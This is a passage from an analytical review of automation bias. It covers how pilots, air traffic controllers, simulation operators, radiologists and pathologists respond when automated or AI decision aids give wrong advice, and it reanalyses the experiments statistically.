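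NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with 48 professional pilots, published in 2001, and found that automation bias persisted in their crews too. Training did not reduce the pilots' errors. The result is weaker evidence than the student experiment about the value of a second person because, as Skitka notes, all the pilots flew in pairs, with no solo pilots for comparison. The study also had only 24 crews, too few to rule out a modest benefit from training like the one among students. Both experiments used explanation and instruction rather than letting trainees experience the automation's failures.

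### Accountability and flight hours

If people relax because they feel the aid has taken over part of the job, holding them accountable might keep them alert. In the 1998 experiment, the researchers varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, but doing so made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever condition they were in. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same link between felt accountability and checking in parallel studies of students and commercial pilots.

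Among the 80 students, those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These are strong associations for a questionnaire, but the students filled it in after the session, when someone who had relied on the aid throughout would naturally agree. Similarly, a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other. The 1998 study tested causation only by imposing accountability, which did not have the intended effect. Airline pilots already face regular checks of their flying, so an experimenter's reminder may have added little.

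According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 paper also found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones, though even the inexperienced pilots flew professionally. The finding doesn't extend to the fire alert, because everyone who received it shut the engine down, leaving no difference for experience to explain. Age could explain the higher susceptibility to omission errors, as it may explain why long-licensed pilots made more gauge errors on the Task Battery. Years of flying with automation that nearly always worked could also explain it, because they would give a senior pilot better grounds than a junior one for expecting an alert.

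In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) offers an explanation based on how pilots learn to judge. Experienced pilots rely heavily on intuition and pattern matching. A novice may calculate when to begin a descent, while a veteran can tell by looking out of the window. Such judgements suit the physical world, where pilots can use size, distance and movement as cues. Mosier argues that in an electronic cockpit, pilots have to check deliberately whether the displays agree with each other and with the selected flight mode, and that a quick impression that all is well can miss a contradiction.

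Mosier's example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg, France. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the setting "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. To recognise the mistake, someone had to read the number together with the mode, which did not take exceptional flying skill. An expert's ability to recognise a normal approach is of little help with this if the number itself looks familiar.

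## What controllers and life-support operators checked before missing a failure

The pilots' memories could not show whether they had looked at the instruments that contradicted the fire warning. Experiments with air traffic controllers and with students running a simulated life-support system did record what people looked at before they missed a failure.

### Controllers and a conflict the aid got wrong

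Controllers watch for conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. For aircraft cruising between airports, that usually means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict aid projects the flight paths forward and warns of conflicts, but the controller can still see the same aircraft on the radar screen.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulation imitated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about keeping aircraft apart. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it failed on one conflict, fewer controllers detected that conflict than when working without the aid. According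 to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, those who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it.

The comparison with manual work shows that these controllers could recognise the conflict and that the aid made them less likely to do so. The experiment on pilots' silent failures had no such comparison. The link between looking and detection is harder to interpret. A controller who spots something odd on the radar will naturally keep looking at it, so some of the extra looking may have been a result of detection rather than its cause.

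In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (2007), Rovira and Parasuraman found a similar pattern. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Missed conflicts tended to do more harm than false alarms, although the difference was marginal. Controllers with imperfect automation felt more confident about managing without it, so they had apparently noticed its faults.

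An aid can make people worse at catching the conflicts it misses and still be worth having. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared performance with and without imperfect aids across 12 studies. One was a 2010 study of certified controllers by Rovira and Parasuraman. When the aid missed a third of conflicts but raised no false alarms, the controllers did about as well as they did without it. They did about half a standard deviation better than unaided when the aid caught every conflict but a quarter of its alerts were false.

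Across all 12 studies, Rein and colleagues estimated that an aid starts to improve performance once it is right about 65% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies, both from one research group, found that an aid made performance worse, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a break-even point.

### When looking less makes sense

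A controller who looks at the radar less because the aid has always been right may be making good use of limited time. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to the idea of complacency in 2000. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations. To prove complacency, researchers therefore have to work out how much checking the situation called for and show that the person did less, not just that they missed a failure or rarely looked.

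A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, r the chance that a check reveals the error and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × L × r > c

Suppose that accepting a wrong output wastes 1,000 seconds, a check takes 5 seconds, and the person recognises 90% of the errors they check. If the aid fails 12% of the time, as it did in Skitka's student experiment, each check saves an average of 0.12 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 108 seconds. If it fails 0.1% of the time, each check saves an average of only 0.9 seconds but takes 5, so checking isn't worthwhile. The break-even failure rate is 5 / 900, or one output in 180.

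This defence is weaker for air traffic control, where a missed conflict could end in a collision. If the loss were a thousand times larger, a 5-second check would be worthwhile even if the aid failed only once in 180,000 outputs. However, checking can have a larger downside than it seems, because a controller who studies one pair of aircraft is not watching the others.

People also rarely know p. An aid that fails 1% of the time, nearly twice the break-even rate in the first example, would still give 100 correct outputs in a row about 37% of the time. Someone who has seen 100 correct outputs in a row therefore has little basis for deciding that checks are a waste of time.

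*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best checking strategy for a simulated flight task with one automated part. In the model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Applying the model to results from an earlier experiment showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, which counts against the idea that they were simply being rational. But they became more efficient over time, which the article treats as inconsistent with complacency. That conclusion assumes that complacency grows over time, but people who start by checking far too little can improve and still check too little.

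### Counting the necessary checks

Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin compared operators' checking with a fixed standard, using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator can accept the diagnosis and order the repair, or first check it against tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each of these is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it appears for ten seconds.

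The program logs every click. The researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Most faults required two to four, and the most complex ones required two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The researchers could then calculate the share of necessary checks each person made. This standard defines a complete check without proving that every check was worth the effort, but it is much more informative than a count of missed failures.

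In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch recruited 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation. The students trained in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all passed a test on identifying and managing the faults. They were therefore trained to operate this simulation but did not have years of professional practice.

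Fourteen students diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 used one of three versions of the aid. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third, the most automated, also carried out those actions once the student approved them. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

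Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 working by hand identified the same fault correctly. The error rate did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid (6, 7 and 5 of 14 students).

The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid got nearly all of the first 18 diagnoses right, while those working by hand got about 91% right. Students with the aid therefore made about 1.6 fewer errors per person on those diagnoses, but 0.36 more per person on the fault that the aid misdiagnosed.

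Commission errors had been less common in one earlier AutoCAMS experiment and more common in another. Manzey and colleagues report a rate of 21% in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, 2008) and 75%, or 18 of 24 people, in *Misuse of diagnostic aids in process control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Because the rates varied this much among similar people using versions of the same simulation, no single figure can represent how often trained operators follow wrong advice.

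While the aid was reliable, the students in the 2012 experiment opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and that share did not fall significantly over two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. Such selective checking would be expected from Moray and Inagaki's argument, and it is hard to call it complacency.

Students also made fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more effort. They made 97.6% of them for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The drop for complex faults was largest among students with the most automated aid, who usually opened the readings but skipped the test adjustments. That aid carried out the repair steps for them, so they may have grown used to not touching the controls.

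### Looking without seeing

Incomplete checking explains only a minority of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened all the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

According to the click records, the students who later caught the aid's error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was reliable. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading, as people do when information seems inconsistent, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

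Manzey and colleagues thought the students had opened the readings without taking in what they showed, and compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since all the students had passed the test and nearly everyone working by hand solved the same fault. It also seems unlikely that the students noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, because that decision should also have taken some extra time.

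As with the controllers and the radar, the extra time may have been a result of noticing the problem, so the timing does not show that a slower look would have helped the operators who missed it.

The second experiment, with 88 other engineering students, tested the explanation more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not made all the necessary checks and five had.

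Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly say why. By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings.

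The three students who remembered a normal flow resemble the airline pilots who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. The students' case is clearer because the log records that they opened the reading, though not whether they paid no attention to the number or misread it because they already had a diagnosis in mind. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, only the student who knew about the contradiction clearly showed strong automation bias. These distinctions are based on very few people, and according to the memory test, only four looked without seeing.

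Some of the students who skipped checks may have been acting rationally, as the rational-monitoring objection holds. A wrong repair order in AutoCAMS mainly meant another minute or so of manual control. If a check takes 10 seconds and would save 60 seconds nine times out of ten when the aid is wrong, checking saves time overall only if the aid fails on more than about 19% of faults. The objection is much weaker for students who opened everything, because they had already spent the time and got no benefit from it.

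Looking without seeing also lowers r, the chance that a check reveals an error. In the earlier example with a loss of 1,000 seconds, if that chance fell from 90% to 10%, the break-even failure rate would rise from 0.56% to 5%. At failure rates between those two, a check would be worth the time only if the operator was attentive. Operators could also follow a rule to open every reading, with a complete log to prove it, and still miss failures.

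Professionals can also look at information without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), *Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks*, in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display and still made errors about the mode. Mosier attributed this kind of mistake to the crew of the Airbus near Strasbourg.

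Expertise may nevertheless help people take in what they look at. *Expertise Differences in Attentional Strategies Related to Pilot Decision Making* (Schriver, Morrow and colleagues, 2008) found that expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant cues when a failure was present. Greater attention to those cues was associated with more accurate decisions.

### The first failure and the second

The second AutoCAMS experiment also tested how people's experience with the aid changes what they do when it fails. The researchers randomly assigned the 88 students, who all used the most automated version of the aid, to four groups of 22. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

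| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure cut the error rate by about three-quarters, which is the first-failure effect. Participants were randomly assigned, so the groups probably did not differ in skill to begin with. The average error rate across everyone, 12.5%, is too low for people facing their first failure and too high for those facing their second.

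The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer made the error after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that people rely on the aid a little more with each correct output. Most of the reliance may already have developed during training, when the aid had always been right.

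Among students who worked through the longer run, an early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not fall back in the same way. They made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. A questionnaire about trust would not have shown this lasting change in behaviour.

Expectation probably accounts for much of the effect, and it matters for pilots too. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combined 35 studies of how pilots in realistic simulators respond to very rare events, such as finding another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed these events much more often when they had no reason to expect them. Many such events don't involve automation, so people may have trouble with a first automation failure partly because it surprises them, not only because they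 trust the machine.

The AutoCAMS students encountered their second failure within about two hours of the first, so the experiment can't show whether one bad experience would still protect an operator a year later.

### Training with the aid's mistakes

If experiencing one failure makes people check more carefully, trainers could stage one in a simulator. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey tested this with AutoCAMS. Some participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only warned that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly, but 21% of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis after training.

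A warning alone also did little in the 2012 experiments. Every student heard that the aid could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses, but 43% of those with the aid in the first experiment still accepted its wrong diagnosis. Extra manual practice had not eliminated complacency on the Task Battery either, and briefings had not reduced errors among professional pilots. Direct experience of the aid's errors has worked better, although the evidence comes mostly from students in one simulation.

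To help, the failures people experience in training have to match the kind they face later. In the other 2008 experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed participants in training to missed alarms, which are faults the aid did not report. This did not make them verify the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and 18 of the 24 followed a wrong one. They may have learned to watch for unreported faults without learning to doubt the diagnoses.

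Years of experience on the job can mislead people in the same way. The GPS faults that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had seen before were usually obvious, but the one off Nantucket was not.

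## Radiologists and pathologists given wrong computer advice

The AutoCAMS operators had trained for a few hours and had to open each reading before they could test a diagnosis. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, train for years, and the evidence against wrong computer advice is usually in the image already in front of them. Catching the error then depends mostly on recognising what the image shows, and domain expertise should help most with that. Most experiments in radiology find that experienced readers resist wrong advice better than beginners, though far from completely. However, an older analysis of breast screening suggests that a computer aid did the most harm to the best readers.

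### Cancers the computer left unmarked

In breast screening, readers examine mammograms, or X-rays of the breast, and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. In Britain the readers include radiologists, breast clinicians and specially trained radiographers, who normally take the X-rays. In 1998 US regulators approved the R2 ImageChecker, a program that marked areas that might be cancer for the reader to assess. In an early evaluation it marked about 90% of cancers, but it also put an average of two marks on each case, so readers learned to expect many false marks.

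A British trial with 50 readers found that the program's marks made no significant difference to their performance on average, but the trial contained few cancers that the program had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had marked the right spot in only 10 of the cancers. It had marked only other areas in 11 and nothing in the remaining 9.

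Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the program's marks. Nobody told them that the program would miss much more than before. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

| Correct decisions | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the program marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
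| Cancers it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases it left unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The unmarked cancers were hard for everyone to detect, and six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. With those six removed, readers still detected more of the unmarked cancers without the computer's marks (54%) than with them (33%).

Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with marks also recalled fewer women in every category, including healthy women, so some of the gap may reflect a greater reluctance to recall anyone.

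Signal detection theory can separate greater reluctance to recall women from a poorer ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. An unmarked case is in effect an output of "nothing here", so recalling the woman means rejecting that output. Readers with the program recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers and 6% of the unmarked healthy cases, a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.7. Readers without it recalled 46% and 12% of the same cases, a d′ of about 1.1. If readers with the program had been just as sensitive and only more reluctant, their 6% false-alarm rate would have gone with a hit rate of about 32%. Their hit rate was 21%, so reluctance accounts for a little over half of the drop from 46%. The calculation is rough because it pools readers and uses nine cancers.

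Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways in which a missing mark could mislead a reader. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly, which would be complacency. Or they may have noticed something faint and decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. The program's makers meant it only to draw attention to possible signs, but a reader who reasons this way is using it to diagnose them. This reasoning has some basis, because when a program marks nearly everything, a missing mark carries more information than a mark does.

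The readers seem not to have noticed how many cancers the program was missing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### The best readers and the hardest cancers

The British trial had found that the marks had no average effect, and no sign that they affected able and less able readers differently. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) suspected that gains and losses had cancelled out. The trial's data were well suited to testing this because all 50 readers had judged all 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the marks and once without.

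They measured the difficulty of a cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the marks. For each reader's skill, they used the unaided score on the same test:

skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled

A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy cases scores 0.60. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

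The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the readings with the marks and another to the readings without them. They used each model to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, and took the difference as their estimate of the marks' effect. The effect appeared to change direction at a skill of about 0.65, so they split the readers there and checked the result in the raw data.

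With the program's marks, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), a gain of less than one cancer per reader. The six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), a loss of about two per reader. Their detection rate for the difficult cancers fell from 40% to about 26%, below the 29% that the other readers had achieved without the marks. The program had correctly marked only 4 of these 15 cancers, so most of the losses probably occurred in cases where it had failed.

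This result is striking, but it comes from six people and calls for caution. The researchers chose the line between the groups after seeing where the effect changed sign, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between them.

Luck may also have contributed to the six readers' loss. People who get the top scores on a test tend to do worse the next time, whatever happens in between, because their scores were partly luck. In this trial, the same reader gave a different recall decision on the same case about 28% of the time. If the six readers' 11-point advantage on the difficult cancers had been pure luck, they would have lost about 11 points on a second reading with no computer involved. A loss of that size is well inside the confidence interval for their measured loss.

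Povyakalo and colleagues rejected this explanation because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they caught. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), and the six had outscored the others on the same cancers where their performance later fell. Some of the 14.5 points is probably luck, so the finding is better treated as a reason to look for harm among skilled readers than as a measurement of it.

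### Simulated AI and years of experience

Modern systems can suggest how to classify the whole mammogram as well as mark a spot on it, so their errors can be definite wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how 27 radiologists responded to such errors by giving them advice that the researchers had chosen but said came from an AI system.

The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means nothing abnormal, 2 means a harmless finding and 5 means probable cancer. The advice was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

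According to *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), an article from the patient organisation Breastcancer.org, 11 of the radiologists had at most two months' experience of reading mammograms, 11 had about 13 months and five had about 11 years. RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, said the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years.

With correct advice, the three groups were almost equally accurate, at 79.7% for the inexperienced, 81.3% for the moderately experienced and 82.3% for the very experienced. With wrong advice, their accuracy was 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, so even the very experienced got more than half of these cases wrong. A decade of reading mammograms therefore gave a good deal more protection against wrong advice than a year, which gave little.

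The large falls from about 80% are measured against results with correct advice, because no one read the mammograms unaided. Correct advice must have accounted for some of the 80%, especially among beginners, who were unlikely to have matched the veterans on their own. Each radiologist also received the correct and the wrong advice on different mammograms, which may not have been equally hard.

A simple model shows how much the missing baseline matters. Let u be a group's unaided accuracy and f the chance that a reader adopts the advice. Suppose that readers adopt correct and wrong advice equally often, and regardless of what they would have answered alone. Then

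accuracy with correct advice = u + (1 − u) × f

accuracy with wrong advice = u × (1 − f)

The difference between the two is f, and u follows from it.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Implied chance of adopting advice (f) | 60% | 57% | 37% |
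| Implied unaided accuracy (u) | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Implied loss from wrong advice, in points | 30 | 32 | 26 |

On these assumptions, the veterans adopted advice much less often than the beginners but lost almost as many percentage points of accuracy to it, because they would have been right more often without it. Most of their 26-point lead under wrong advice would then come from being better radiologists rather than from being better at resisting the advice. The assumptions are too simple, since a good radiologist should reject wrong advice more often than correct advice, but the published figures still fit several explanations of how experience affects performance.

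More experienced readers were clearly less swayed by advice that overstated the danger. On the researchers' measure of how far wrong advice shifted readers towards too high a category, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

A clinic would soon stop using a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases, and a good system can have a positive net effect even if radiologists follow many of its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, contrasts such experiments with a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial measured results for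 the whole programme, so it does not show what individual radiologists did when the AI was wrong.

Radiologists who classify an image correctly may still follow wrong computer advice when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, wrong AI estimates of cancer risk significantly worsened management decisions but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of BI-RADS scores. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Dratsch and colleagues scored only the classification, so they may have missed errors of this kind.

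### False alarms on brain scans

An experiment that also measures readers' performance without AI is a clearer test of the effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers examine scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Three were trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. Each reader judged 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without.

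The study used real AI errors. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm, usually a vessel loop or a small natural widening where one vessel branches off another. The researchers first showed readers five examples in which the AI's marks were right, then required them to look at its marks before the original images.

Readers rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they gave the falsely marked spots a 1, which the researchers called "unremarkable".

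| | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The AI's marks changed the trainees' minds but did not change the neuroradiologists' total. A difference in unaided performance on these spots cannot explain this, because without the AI the two groups had dismissed them equally often. Most of the ratings that rose with the AI had been a confident 1 without it, so the marks also swayed readers who had been sure.

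The trainees recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 falsely marked spots, up from 9. The neuroradiologists recommended one for 6, down from 8.

The same trainees benefited most from the AI when it was right. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI, which matched their seniors. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not statistically significant in this small study. A hospital might well accept that trade-off, since a missed aneurysm can kill, while a needless MRI usually takes time and causes worry. Nearly all the readers said they would rather have false marks than missed aneurysms.

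With only three people per group, one unusually stubborn neuroradiologist could have shaped the result. Two readers also said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI mark even if they doubted it, so a recommendation for an MRI does not prove that the reader failed to detect the false alarm. However, the trainees' ratings, which covered only what they saw, moved in the same direction.

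The researchers selected scans with false marks, not scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, so the neuroradiologists' good record covers only commission errors. Several readers assumed that the makers had tuned the system to miss almost nothing, and they worried little about what it might overlook, which could make them prone to omission errors.

### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared how 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers read X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant said whether an examination showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its percentage confidence. They could change their answer after each step. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of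 the 21 examinations here, and it was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong answers.

| Accuracy | Before AI | After AI diagnosis | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |

Wrong advice reduced the students' performance by more than twice as many percentage points as it did the qualified radiographers'. The qualified group also gained slightly more from correct advice, so they were not simply ignoring the computer. They seem to have been better at judging when to follow it.

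The table also shows why a baseline is needed. Across all participants, correct advice from the AI raised accuracy by 13 points, from 49.2% to 62.6%, and wrong advice lowered it by 5, from 62.3% to 57.5%. Comparing only the accuracies after advice gives a difference of just 5 points, which understates the effect of the advice because participants started out much better on the examinations that the AI got wrong.

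The evidence for this difference between the groups is weak. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between students and qualified staff in any condition. Each person judged only three examinations, and the qualified radiographers' figure for wrong advice is based on 39 final decisions. Over 40% of participants used a mobile phone, on which a hairline fracture is easy to miss. Qualified staff benefit less from their training when the screen hides such details. There is firmer evidence that students changed their minds more often. They reported doing so after the AI's diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers, a significant difference.

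### Pathologists and a percentage

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The estimate is hard to make by eye, and experts often disagree.

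The participants judged 20 images on their own and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a working system, was accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the others. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of test.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold alone followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. In 29 cases the AI turned a wrong judgement into a right one. By that count the AI led to slightly more errors than corrections, yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with it than without it. This is possible because the count includes only changes that cross 25%, so it includes a slip from 26% to 24% but leaves out a large improvement that stays on one side.

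The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, where this error could not occur. The rate must have been higher among estimates where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any AI, since a pathologist who estimates 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI to measure how often that happens.

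The experts' final answers fell about midway between their own first estimate and the AI's, with slightly more weight on their own. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI suggest 40% would typically finish near 30%, on the other side of the cutoff. A person can thus make a commission error without accepting the AI's answer. A ten-second countdown did not make such reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, off by an average of 28 points compared with 19 without the countdown.

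More experienced participants gave the AI less weight. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it fully, the average was 0.51, and it was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could also lead experienced pathologists to underuse good advice. Because lower reliance reduces the influence of both good and bad advice, it is not in itself evidence of better detection.

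### Who is harmed most

Taken at face value, the 2013 analysis implies that a computer aid harms the best readers most, while the later experiments imply that it harms beginners most.

| | Who counted as more expert | What the computer got wrong | Who fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Povyakalo and colleagues | The six best unaided scores of 50 | Mostly cancers without a correct mark | The experts, on difficult cancers |
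| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists with about a decade of mammography | Wrong category | Beginners, with no unaided baseline |
| Kim and colleagues | Certified neuroradiologists | False marks | Beginners |
| Rainey and colleagues | Qualified staff rather than students | Wrong diagnosis, in either direction | Students, by a small margin |
| Rosbach and colleagues | More years in pathology | Wrong percentage | Not compared, but experts relied on the AI less |

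The studies picked out different kinds of people. Povyakalo and colleagues selected readers by their score on the day, and all 50 were working professionals, so even the "less discriminating" 44 were experts by the standards of the later studies. The other four studies used years or qualifications, which are an imperfect guide to skill. A radiologist with 15 years' experience could easily have been among the 44. It is quite possible that a decade of practice protects people compared with two months, and that among those with a decade of practice, the performance of the most skilled can fall furthest. Selecting by score also lets luck affect the comparison in a way that selecting by years does not.

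Part of the disagreement comes from counting losses in percentage points. Suppose every reader dismisses a third of the difficult cancers they would otherwise have recalled, because the aid did not mark them. The share recalled would fall from 40% to 27% for the best readers and from 29% to 20% for the others. The best readers would lose more points even though everyone was equally susceptible. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because it predicts a substantial loss for the other readers too, and Povyakalo and colleagues gave no matching figure for them on the difficult cancers. The aid's correct marks on a few of those cancers may have offset some of the other readers' loss.

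The kind of error probably matters more. A false mark on a brain scan points to one spot, and the evidence against it is at that spot. A neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of vessel loops can recognise another one at once. The airline pilots also faced an explicit false alarm, a fire warning, and all of them followed it, but the evidence against it was on other displays. Expertise seems to help most when the wrong output directs the expert to the evidence against it.

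A missing mark gives readers no location to check. If they respond by searching less, skill in interpreting what they find is of little use. If they respond by dismissing faint signs, the best readers may be the most affected, because they notice more of them. That would explain why the six did worse on the cancers that most readers could not see at all. This remains a conjecture, because nobody recorded what those readers looked at. The figures from Alberdi and colleagues fit it loosely. The gap between readers with and without the program was 25 points for unmarked cancers and 13 points for cancers marked in the wrong place.

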